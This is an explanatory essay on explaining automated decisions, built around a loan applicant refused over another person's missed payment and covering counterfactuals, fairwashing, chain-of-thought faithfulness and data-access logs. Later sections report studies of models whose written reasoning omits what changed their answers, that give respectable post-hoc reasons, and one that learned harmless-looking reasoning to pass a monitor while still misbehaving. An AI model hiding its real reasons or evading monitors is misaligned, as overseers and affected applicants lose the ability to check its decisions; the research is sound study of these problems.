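| Income of 38 instead of 32 | 340 |
| One missed payment instead of two | 350 |
| Debt ratio of 20 instead of 35 | 340 |
| Income of 35 and debt ratio of 27.5 | 340 |

All four counterfactuals are true, and mathematics alone cannot determine which change is the smallest. The lender has to decide how many euros of income equal one missed payment. If it chooses €10,000, an extra €6,000 of income is a smaller change than one fewer missed payment, but if it chooses €3,000, the extra income is the larger change.

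Only the counterfactual about missed payments points towards the error. If the lender tells Ana that she would have received the loan with one missed payment instead of two, she has a reason to ask where the second came from. If it tells her that an income of €38,000 would have been enough, everything she reads about herself is correct, and she might spend a year trying to earn another €6,000 while the other person's missed payment stays on her file.

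The lender chooses which counterfactual to send. A dishonest lender could pick the one least likely to cause it trouble, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking". An honest lender might make the same choice, because good advice concerns things people can change. Ana can look for a better-paid job but cannot undo a missed payment from last year. A program designed to give practical advice would therefore tend to leave out the missed payment, which is the entry that is wrong.

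### Would following the explanation work?

An explanation can be true and still be poor advice. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested this on refusals made by computer versions of seven written rule systems, including US public housing, food assistance and student aid. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of the refusals. The models were given the rules they explained, so the results do not show whether a language model can report its own reasoning.

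In one case, a family applied for public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit. They also owned a home they could live in, which was a separate ground for refusal. A model's explanation correctly gave their high assets as the reason, but if the family reduced their assets and applied again, the agency would still refuse them because of the home. In six of the seven systems, when several independent reasons applied, applicants could almost never reverse a refusal by fixing just one. In 37 per cent of the explanations of such refusals that stated at least one reason in full, the applicant could not succeed by changing only the facts mentioned.

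The strongest commercial models gave workable explanations for 92 to 99 per cent of refusals with several reasons, compared with 23 to 70 per cent for small open models. When there were four or more reasons, even the commercial models averaged only 84 per cent. Asking for every applicable rule helped the weaker models considerably. These figures come from artificial combinations of facts, so they do not show how often real applicants receive useless advice. They do support Arunkumar V's recommendation to build explanations from the decision procedure itself, because a lender that checks a counterfactual by running the whole procedure cannot overlook a second ground for refusal.

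An explanation that tells an applicant what to change can be wrong by the time she has made the change. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. Her bank advises her to increase the balance to $14,000. Her plan to save for two years assumes that the model will still accept her at 34 and that having more than $14,000 would not count against her. With a complicated model, either assumption could be false.

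Their solution is an explanation card, which gives an explanation together with the conditions under which it holds. In their example, a model trained on German credit data rejects an applicant who has no savings, and the bank suggests that she save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice holds for any larger amount as long as she does not open a checking account, but a change in her job or in the number of her dependants could alter the decision. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with no such region of stability, either around the suggested change or around the person's current data, does not provide reliable information about how the model behaves. They have not yet tested whether the cards help people.

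A card would show Ana that the income counterfactual leaves her no margin. An income of 38 brings her to exactly 340, so the lender would refuse her again if her debt ratio rose from 35 to 36. With one fewer missed payment, she would have ten points to spare, and her debt ratio could rise to 40. But she could not learn from the card that her file is wrong, because the lender would calculate the card from the same file.

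### Explanations made to look fair

*The Bouncer Problem* (2019) concludes that when an organisation runs its model on its own computers and sends users only the results and explanations, those explanations cannot guarantee that there was no discrimination. Ana's lender has told the truth so far, but suppose it had really refused her because of her neighbourhood. It could look for an innocent formula that also refuses her, such as one based on missed payments, and present that as the explanation. Ana would see only one refusal and an explanation that fits it, so she could not detect the deception.

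Researchers have also manipulated explanation methods. Popoola and Sheppard review experiments in which SHAP and LIME failed to reveal that a model was discriminating. Both methods test a model on artificial people, so a developer can build a model that discriminates against real applicants but not against artificial ones. Presenting an unfair model as fair is usually called "fairwashing". According to *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), a misleading explanation built for one group of complainants can rationalise later unfair decisions about other people, and the technique carries over from one model to another. Both properties make fairwashing hard to detect.

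Most of this work is several years old, but newer methods have not removed the problem. Popoola and Sheppard argue that no method that explains a finished model from outside can certify that the model reasons fairly, because that would require causal assumptions that the data alone cannot confirm. Ana therefore has to trust her lender's explanation unless someone with access to the model checks it, though this does not mean that such explanations are usually dishonest.

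### Do explanations help people judge decisions?

Even accurate information can make people trust a bad model. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model to predict whether law graduates would pass the US bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, it was still right 93.7 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if it had predicted that everyone would pass.

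The researchers asked 83 people to judge eight candidates with the model's help. The first group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on where computer scientists had developed the model. The second also saw accuracy statistics, and the third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's figures and profiles of similar candidates. Everything the researchers added was correct, but none of it revealed what the model used to make its predictions. People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the others, and rated it as more trustworthy than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people noticed a possible problem with race or gender, a larger proportion than in either of the other groups, but nobody in any group fully worked out how the model decided.

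Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature attributions, which would have shown that the model used only race and gender. Their result therefore suggests that a lender could reassure its customers with a long, accurate report that omits the important facts, but it does not count against faithful explanations.

Some explanations help people notice unfairness. In *Explaining Models* (2019), an experiment on fairness judgements, explanations of individual cases exposed unequal treatment more effectively than general descriptions of the model. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues asked 48 people without legal training to decide whether to grant parole. Each person decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart warning of possible ethnic bias. Their decisions showed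 significantly less sex and ethnic bias with the warnings than when they decided alone.

The warnings may account for only a little of the improvement in fairness. The researchers had balanced the recommendations so that they favoured no group, and adding the warnings improved fairness only marginally over the recommendations alone. They also generated the warnings at random, so the experiment tested how people respond to a warning, not whether a real system could produce an accurate one.

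The participants in these experiments were judging other people's cases. The closest evidence on people who are refused comes from *The explanation dialogues* (2025), in which experts assessed explanations of a bank's automated decisions. The experts generally found the explanations incomplete and hard to understand, and did not think customers could use them to check whether a decision was lawful or to contest it. A more informative study would give refused applicants different explanations and count how many found a real mistake and got it corrected.

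### Which mistakes can a counterfactual reveal?

An explanation can tell a person why a decision was made without helping her show that it was wrong. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused her because of a short credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio. The explanation presents the decision as final and gives her nothing she can use to challenge it.

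Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask which mistakes a counterfactual could help someone contest. By their standard, the counterfactual only has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review.

Discrimination is the most promising case. If an employer's model would have offered Kenji an interview had he been white, with everything else unchanged, he has strong grounds for complaint. One more year of experience might also have been enough, and a program looking for the smallest change might report only that. Huang and Grote think he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race anyway. An applicant may also have to test combinations of characteristics, because a model might reject a woman who isn't white and accept her only if both her race and her gender were changed. Two such characteristics give three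 possible changes to test, and ten give 1,023.

A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital's model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun. It would not have done so if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual about his diet gives him a good argument against the prediction, if he knows enough medicine to recognise it.

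Counterfactuals are least suited to cases where the data are wrong. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual that mentions the ratio would alert her to the error, but nothing ensures that the bank will send that one. They recommend simply asking applicants to confirm that their records are correct, which would also work for Ana.

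Freiesleben and colleagues are more pessimistic because they ask for enough evidence to overturn a decision. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the lender would accept someone almost identical to Ana. The mistake might be to accept the other person, or the difference in treatment might be justified, as when a lender accepts applicants at 18 and refuses them at 17. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that counterfactuals and LIME, even combined with sound intuitions about how a model should behave, establish only that there is an error somewhere near the person.

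They consider other kinds of evidence stronger. One is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender could have trained ten such models, and four of them would have accepted Ana. Either those four or the other six are wrong about whether her data warrant a loan, so a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her. She might also have relevant evidence that the model never considers, such as a signed contract for a better job. The third kind is proof that the data are wrong, which is the kind that applies in her actual case. If she proves that the second missed payment belongs to someone else, her score becomes 350, and the lender cannot defend the refusal without doubting its own formula.

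The two papers are compatible. A counterfactual about missed payments could prompt Ana to ask for a review, and the outcome would then depend on proof of whose payment it was.

### Letting people ask their own questions

To reduce the lender's control over what applicants learn, Huang and Grote propose letting applicants test a limited number of changes they choose themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend this and call it "what-if access". Ana could enter an income of 32, one missed payment and a debt ratio of 35, and see that the lender would have accepted her. Kenji could change only his race and see whether the decision changed.

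The limit is meant to protect the model and other people's data. If Ana's lender showed her the exact score each time, she could work out its whole formula, which has one constant and three weights, from four well-chosen tests. A complex model would take many more tests, but with enough answers someone could still copy it or infer sensitive information. Huang and Grote accept that a limit makes it harder to find the right counterfactual, and would weigh privacy against what is at stake for the applicant.

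People would also have to know what to ask. Kyle Behm, for example, might not have thought to test whether he was rejected because of his answers to the personality tests. Huang and Grote therefore propose caseworkers, as Vredenburgh does, which would be much more expensive than an automatic message. Ana would only need to see her file first. She could then use a single test to confirm that the mistake had changed the result.

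### Should the lender justify the decision instead?

Górski argues that consumers need a justification more than a technical explanation. A judge has to give reasons that support her judgment, and if she relies on an expert witness, she cannot just say that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard. It should set out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and connect them in an argument that the customer and a supervisor can follow.

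European law already requires some explanation of fully automated credit decisions, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case. Górski complains that lenders can meet such requirements with lists of weights that mean little to customers, which he calls a "regulatory fiction". He draws partly on earlier research in which he and his colleagues showed lawyers the output of explanation methods, such as passages with the most influential words marked, and found that the lawyers were unsure how to interpret it.

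This standard would help Ana more than a list of weights, because the facts of her case would include the two missed payments. It would also help the SCHUFA customers who understood their scores but saw no good reason for the criteria. But a lender can write a sound justification for a decision made on other grounds. If the model had refused Ana because of her neighbourhood, an employee could still send her a persuasive letter about missed payments, and every sentence in it might be true. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft these justifications, with logical rules to keep them accurate. That would make persuasive letters easy to produce, so someone would still have to compare them with a faithful explanation of what the model did.

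## Can a language model's written reasoning serve as the record of why it decided?

A lender that writes its reasons after a decision can leave out what produced the decision. It might hope to avoid this by using a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which can write out its reasoning before it decides. Suppose Ana's lender replaces its formula with such a model. The model writes that her income is modest for the loan, that two missed payments suggest trouble repaying, and that a debt ratio of 35 leaves little room for another instalment. Then it writes "refuse", and the lender stores the text as its record of why it turned her down.

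Researchers call this kind of text a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30. Models often do better when they work like this. They produce text in small pieces, each depending on everything before it, so having already written "13" can help a model arrive at 30. This makes written reasoning look more like a real record than feature attributions and counterfactuals, which people usually calculate after the decision.

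Developers do not necessarily train models to describe their own reasoning accurately. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that the published training methods for some well-known reasoning models mainly reward correct final answers. This encourages text that helps a model reach the right answer, whether or not the text describes how the model got there.

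### What would make the text faithful?

Barez and colleagues set several conditions for a model's written reasoning. Each step has to affect the decision, so the remark about Ana's debt fails if the model would have refused her even after writing that her debt ratio was comfortable. The decision has to depend on the stated reasons and not on something they conceal. The text has to include every important cause, though not every calculation inside the model. They also ask for sound reasoning, but concede that a text could faithfully report bad reasoning.

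They doubt that current models can meet these conditions consistently, because a model does many things in parallel and a text can only describe one sequence of steps. They cite a study that traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying digits from one column to the next, as taught in school.

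### Does the text mention what changed the answer?

The most common test of faithfulness uses a planted hint. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with an addition such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint has probably changed its answer, and the researcher checks whether the written reasoning mentions it. The result is a simple proportion:

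disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

In a 2025 study that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length, did so about 39 per cent of the time. Another study that year found rates of 59 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training. Training a model to reason therefore seems to help, but even in the second study DeepSeek-R1 left out the hint in about two cases out of five.

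Loan applications contain details that should not affect the decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on 2,500 artificial loan applications, as well as on hiring and university admissions. They made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing, and compared the decisions. They counted a factor as an unmentioned influence if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the pairs with different outcomes.

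Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and it cited religion in neither decision. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Across all the applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points, and Google's Gemma 3 27B favoured applicants with good English by 4.8 points.

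These effects are small, and about a third of those found across the three tasks had confidence intervals that included zero, so the individual figures are uncertain. A rewritten application may also differ in ways the researchers did not intend. They use "bias" to mean any systematic effect on decisions, which need not be unfair. But the findings are still evidence against using the model's written reasoning as a record of why it decided. Ana would see only one account of the debt ratio, and either one would look to her like ordinary lending practice.

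Written reasoning that mentions such a factor can also mislead. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models did, and in loan cases it typically dismissed them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count a dismissal as a mention, so their method would not list the factor as an unmentioned influence even if it had affected the decision. A reader would need further evidence before believing the dismissal.

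### Does changing the text change the answer?

Researchers can also alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", perhaps because the model could reach the answer in several ways.

Some text in a model's reasoning has a large effect on its answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. The models almost always included Albert Einstein. The researchers then added a sentence to the model's reasoning that gave a reason to leave him out, worded as if the model had written it. One version gave the plausible-sounding reason that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. The other said that he was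 human and the model hated humans. The researchers did the same with 50 questions, and afterwards asked the models why they had left the item out.

| Model | Named the item, nothing inserted | Named it, plausible reason inserted | Named it, hateful reason inserted | Gave the plausible reason when asked | Gave the hateful reason when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
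| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The inserted sentences clearly influenced the lists, but when asked about the omission, the models usually gave a different, respectable reason, such as wanting to represent a range of fields. The situation was artificial because the models had not written the inserted sentences themselves. The result still suggests that Ana's lender should not treat reasoning written before a decision as interchangeable with an answer to a later question. If an employee asks the model next month why it refused her, it will write a new answer, which may not match even the reasoning in her file.

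The lender may not have the original reasoning. Hao and colleagues had to leave out commercial models whose developers do not make the reasoning public. A lender using one of these models might have only the decision and whatever explanation the model gave with it.

An employee might also make the decision and ask a language model to write up the reasons. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a person's decision, producing a plausible rationale for it and explaining it. A model that receives Ana's file and the word "refused" can easily produce a plausible rationale, but that text would not be evidence of what the employee had in mind.

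### When does the model settle on an answer?

Even if the text contains the right reasons, it may give a false impression of when they mattered. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each written step, they used the model's internal state to estimate how likely it was to give the correct answer. They treated the answer as settled once this probability passed 30 per cent, and checked whether the text had stated it yet. The text and the internal estimate agreed at only 61.9 per cent of steps.

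The most common mismatch, at 58 per cent of those detected, was continued deliberation in the text after the estimate had stopped changing. Much of this text seems to have had no effect on the models' answers, since their accuracy barely changed when the researchers replaced it with other text. When the researchers cut the reasoning short at one of these steps, the models were right 7.8 percentage points more often than when they cut it short at a random step.

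A threshold of 30 per cent is a loose definition of "settled", although Li and colleagues got similar results with thresholds from 10 to 50 per cent. Their measure also concerns timing, and an early decision does not make the stated reasons false. A loan officer might decide on the first page of a file and still give his reasons accurately. But if the model settled on refusing Ana as soon as it reached the missed payments, and only then wrote about her income and debts, her record would wrongly suggest that it had weighed all three.

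### Right answers with wrong steps

Ordinary prose is hard to check mechanically, so Puduppully and colleagues used artificial school maths problems in which a program can verify every step. They trained small models only on correct, concise solutions to problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on harder ones. On problems with 15 operations, almost every correct answer came with valid reasoning. On problems with 23, the model got 58 per cent of the answers right, but 31.6 per cent of those correct answers came with invalid reasoning.

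More than half of these invalid texts had no errors of form or arithmetic. Typically, a step used the wrong quantity. If two quantities both equal 21, a model can use the wrong one and still get the right total. In the same way, if Ana's file showed two missed payments and two credit cards, a model might take the "two" in "two missed payments" from the number of cards. Somebody would have to compare the text with the file to notice the mistake.

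In another experiment, the researchers scrambled part of the reasoning in the training examples. With about 30 per cent of the sentences scrambled, the model solved 75 per cent of problems with 15 operations, while a model that wrote no reasoning solved 25 per cent. None of the first model's reasoning was valid, so text can evidently help a model reach an answer without being a correct derivation of it. Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their figures directly to the most advanced models, which are much larger. They also did not measure whether the text matched the models' internal calculations.

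### Is an omission the same as a falsehood?

Barez and colleagues conclude from such evidence that nobody should rely on written reasoning as an explanation without checking it by other means. To see how often researchers do so, they had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7 per cent, the method or safety argument depended on the text being a faithful account. This was true of 14 of the 35 papers in medicine and 3 of the 13 in law and finance. Thirteen papers are too few to support a conclusion about law and finance, and the survey did not examine what lenders do in practice.

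The main reply to an earlier version of their paper is Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which argues that the hint test treats incomplete text as unfaithful. Any readable account of a model's calculations has to leave things out, and leaving out the professor does not make the rest untrue. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, the hint test classed at least 80 per cent of the texts from three small models as unfaithful, but other tests often gave different results. When the researchers replaced some of these texts with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent in one, which shows that the text had affected the answer in those cases.

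They also asked whether a hint can work through text that never mentions it. Let x be the question, x′ the question with the hint, c the reasoning written for x and c′ the reasoning written for x′. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then:

direct effect of the hint = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

effect through the text = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

To measure the hint's effect through the text, the researchers give the model the original question without the hint, together with the reasoning it wrote when given the hint. Suppose this raises the probability of answer B from 10 to 35 per cent. The extra 25 points must come from the text, even if it contains nothing about a professor. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a reliable effect through the text for all three small models on every set of questions, so the reasoning helped determine the answer rather than only justifying it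 afterwards.

Their third argument is that models are more likely to mention a hint at least once if they have more attempts. With 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the other two models stayed below 50 per cent. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in hidden data or in marks beside the answers.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not prove the rest of a text false. This matters less to Ana than to researchers, because she needs to know what decided her case. If her religion changed the outcome and the record covers only her debts, it will mislead her even if every sentence in it had some effect on the decision. The model might have mentioned religion in one of 16 attempts, but that would not help her, since her lender keeps only one. Barez and colleagues now accept that hint tests can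 overstate the problem, but they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

They also respond to the objection that people give unreliable reasons too, arguing that in important matters others can question a person's account and check it against documents, whereas people often accept a model's reasoning without such a check. They cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to misbehave. A lender could have the same problem if its provider trained the model until its reasoning passed a compliance check, because the written reasoning might look better while the decisions stayed the same.

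### Reasoning that the task requires

A better defence of written reasoning applies only to hard tasks. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, those steps must be part of how it reaches the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model cannot perform well without it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes similar evidence that the text plays a larger role in hard problems and in models trained specifically to reason.

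This defence offers little support in a case like Ana's, because weighing an income, two missed payments and a debt ratio takes so little calculation that a capable model could probably decide without writing out any reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues also note that even when a model needs its written reasoning, that reasoning may not contain everything the model used.

Models also need written steps for fewer tasks than before. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models solve harder problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, while earlier models could only do this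 for problems that would take about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better performance in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. If so, a lender that upgrades its model may get better decisions and less informative records.

### What would the text prove about Ana's refusal?

The stored text is good evidence of what the model wrote before it refused Ana. The words "two missed payments" could alert her to the mistake in her file, whether or not the mistake affected the decision.

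An oversight body can learn more from what the text includes than from what it leaves out. If the model gave Ana's neighbourhood as a reason for refusing her, that would justify an investigation, though it would not prove that the neighbourhood changed the outcome. If the text did not mention her neighbourhood, the lender could not use the omission to show that the neighbourhood had played no part, because the models in the loan experiment regularly left out factors that had changed their decisions.

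A single what-if test on a corrected file would no longer show whether the mistake caused Ana's rejection, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The lender would have to run the same model many times on each version of her file. If the model approved her in 90 of 100 runs with one missed payment and in 5 of 100 with two, she would have strong evidence that the mistake affected the decision, whatever reasons the model had written down.

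## What does a record of data access show that an explanation does not?

Even a perfectly faithful account of why the model refused Ana would not tell her where the second missed payment came from. A data-access record, which lists what the lender read about her, could. For Ana's application, a detailed record might look like this:

| Time | Read by | Item | Source | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
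| 10:02:11 | Scoring system | Income of €32,000 | Ana's application form | Credit decision |
| 10:02:12 | Scoring system | Missed payment, phone contract | Credit bureau file, born 4 May 1991 | Credit decision |
| 10:02:12 | Scoring system | Missed payment, credit card | Credit bureau file, born 19 August 1978 | Credit decision |
| 10:02:13 | Scoring system | Debt ratio of 35 | Credit bureau file, born 4 May 1991 | Credit decision |

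Ana was born in 1991, so the third row cannot be about her. She can see this without knowing that the lender deducts 40 points for a missed payment, or even that it uses a formula. In the EU, she could then act on the error. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to any available information about the source of data that did not come from them. It also lets them have inaccurate data corrected, and restrict the use of a disputed item while the organisation checks it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) sets out the regulation's main provisions in *Case C-579/21* (2023).

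Ana could not learn from the record why she was refused. A second lender could read the same four items, ignore missed payments and refuse her because of her debts, and its access record would match the first lender's line by line. If both missed payments really were Ana's, the first lender would still give her 310 points and the same explanation, and only the date of birth in the record's third row would be different. Ana would need the explanation to learn which items counted and the record to check whether they were hers.

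A record of data access can also support a claim that something played no part in a decision, which a language model's written reasoning cannot do. If a complete record shows that the model never received Ana's address, the lender has good evidence that her neighbourhood did not affect the decision. The model could still have inferred her neighbourhood from other data, such as the branch where she applied.

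This depends on how detailed the record is. A record that said only "scoring system read Ana's credit file" would not have revealed the mistake. The table above would not have revealed it either if the bureau had merged the two people's files before the lender asked for them, because every row would then show Ana's date of birth. She would then need the bureau's own records to find out where the payment came from.

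### What Estonians found in their records

Since 2017, people in Estonia have been able to log in to the state portal and use a data tracker to see which institutions have read their data in government databases. Some of the first users found entries they could not explain. According to ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale*, people saw that doctors had read their data even though they had not had an appointment for some time.

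When a family doctor opened a patient's record, the system also automatically fetched the names and identity codes of the patient's immediate relatives. This added an entry to each relative's history, even though the doctor was treating someone else. The unemployment insurance fund, notaries and many other bodies were making similar queries without a valid legal reason. A spokeswoman for the data protection inspectorate said the tracker had shown that many institutions used the broad query even for services that did not need relatives' data. Institutions where the problem had been found were already changing their systems.

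No explanation of a decision could have exposed this fault, because nobody had made a decision about the relatives. The tracker worked here because people could recognise when a query made no sense given their own lives. An auditor looking at millions of valid-looking queries might easily miss it. Liisa Pakosta, the justice and digital affairs minister, says the tracker has since helped to identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack (Daily Baltic, *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases*, 2026), but she gave no details that would show how much it contributed.

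Joining the tracker has been voluntary, and Tähismaa (2026), in *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks*, reports that only 22 of more than 300 state databases have joined. On 26 November 2026 the government approved a bill that would make joining compulsory by the end of 2030 at the latest, and the bill now goes to parliament. Until the other databases join, someone who finds no entries in the tracker cannot conclude that nobody has read her data.

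The government has already made visibility a condition of access to the enforcement register, an especially sensitive source through which authorities query bank accounts. In October 2026 the ministry cut off the police and the Internal Security Service because they had not connected to the tracker in time, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies' access to enforcement register* (2026). The tax board and the bailiffs met the deadline and kept their access. The head of the security service replied that the law does not require the tracker for security work (Daily Baltic, *Kapo seeks restored access to enforcement register*, 2026).

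An earlier dispute over the same register shows that a record of who read the data does not establish whether they were allowed to. In 2025 the ministry suspended the access of Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit after an inspection found that it had obtained bank statements without an adequate legal basis or the account holder's consent. Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026) reports that the Chancellor of Justice, who reviews whether laws and officials respect the constitution, said parliament should decide whether an agency may see such statements. An account holder who had seen an entry for the unit would have known that it had read her statements, but she would have needed a lawyer or the Chancellor to tell her whether this was lawful.

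### Was the stated purpose the real one?

A computer can record when data was read and which account read it, but someone has to fill in the purpose column, and what they write may be false. The CJEU dealt with this problem in *Case C-579/21* (*Pankki S*), which involved a Finnish bank.

J.M., who was both an employee and a customer of the bank, learned in 2014 that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times in November and December 2013. The bank later dismissed him. On 29 May 2018, four days after the GDPR began to apply, he asked who had looked, on which dates and why. The bank explained why but refused to name anyone. One of the customers J.M. advised was owed money by a person with J.M.'s surname, so the internal audit department had checked whether J.M. was the debtor and had a conflict of interest, and concluded that he had none.

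The court held that people have a right to know the dates and purposes of such readings. They can obtain the names of employees who acted on the organisation's instructions only if they need them to exercise their rights effectively, and even then the employees' own rights have to be taken into account. According to the CJEU, a copy of the log may be necessary to give someone this information, partly because a log shows how often and how intensively staff consulted the data. The person can use those details to test the stated purpose. A handful of readings in one week would fit the bank's explanation about a debtor with the same surname, but dozens over two months would be harder to reconcile with it.

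This is a modest test, and the court seems to have recognised that. J.M. doubted the purpose that the bank had given him, and his colleagues' names would not have settled that doubt. He did not claim that they had acted without instructions. The court answered that someone who remains unconvinced can complain to the data protection authority, which can demand any information it needs from the bank. The authority could then read the statements that every employee involved had given to the auditors.

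The bank's explanation also shows that J.M. came close to being in Ana's position. The bank opened his file because of a shared surname, and less careful auditors might have recorded another man's debt as his. To find that out, he would have needed to see which items the auditors read and what they concluded, because the dates alone would not have shown it.

### How would anyone know that the record is complete?

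J.M. already knew that somebody had looked at his data. Someone who doesn't know this depends on the organisation to log every access, including any it would prefer to hide. Estonia's Information System Authority supplies a common protocol, according to its *Data tracker*, but the owner of each database must build the service that reports how its data were used. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the institutions that people want to check.

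DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, proposed a more ambitious system when its health division was processing patient records for British hospitals. *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit* (Suleyman and Laurie, 2017) described a ledger that would gain an entry each time anything interacted with a piece of data. The entry would also give the reason, for example that the software had compared a blood test with the national health service's method for detecting acute kidney injury. Outsiders could detect any later change to an entry. Authorised hospital staff would search the ledger as entries were added and set alarms for unusual activity, and hospitals might eventually give patients or patient groups access too.

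Protecting the entries from alteration was easier than making sure that every reading of the data produced one. Suleyman and Laurie listed "no blind spots" as the first of their technical challenges, because even a ledger that nobody can alter is misleading if some program can read data without leaving an entry. To rule that out, they expected to need mathematical proofs about the software as well as expert audits of the code and the data centre. They also saw that a patient's data pass between hospitals, computer systems and wearable devices, so the trail can break wherever one system hands data to another. The trail could break in the same way between the credit bureau and Ana's lender.

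Although the patient privacy group medConfidential (2017) was sharply critical of DeepMind's dealings with hospitals, it called the project "vital for AI safety at scale". But progress was slower than the announcement suggested. In its reply to a panel of independent reviewers, DeepMind Health (2017) was still promising only "first steps" for later that year: logging every access to stored patient data by people and machines, starting to reduce the need for manual checks of the code, and giving hospitals the reports they asked for. In 2018 DeepMind announced that its health team would move to Google, which said in 2021 that it would retire the team's main hospital app. The 2017 documents are therefore useful for their account of the difficulties, but they contain no evidence about what hospitals or patients learned from the ledger.

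### What changes when a system learns from data

Access records suit a system that looks up facts and applies a rule to them. But developers also use data earlier, when they train a model on the files of past borrowers.

An access record for the training run would be accurate but nearly useless to any of the borrowers. It would show that the training program read 10,000 files on a certain afternoon to build a credit model, and every borrower would have the same entry. Suppose the lender used these files to decide to deduct 40 points for each missed payment. All 10,000 borrowers helped to produce that number, but nobody can trace it back to any one of them. Language models are a partial exception, since they sometimes memorise passages from their training text and repeat them.

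Even at the moment of decision, reading an item is different from relying on it. A lender may read a phone number only to confirm an applicant's identity. Ana's debt ratio affected her score, but with a ratio of 30 she would have scored 320 and the lender would still have refused her. If the lender gives her whole file to a language model, the record may contain a single entry for it, which will be the same whether the model relied on one line or on every page.

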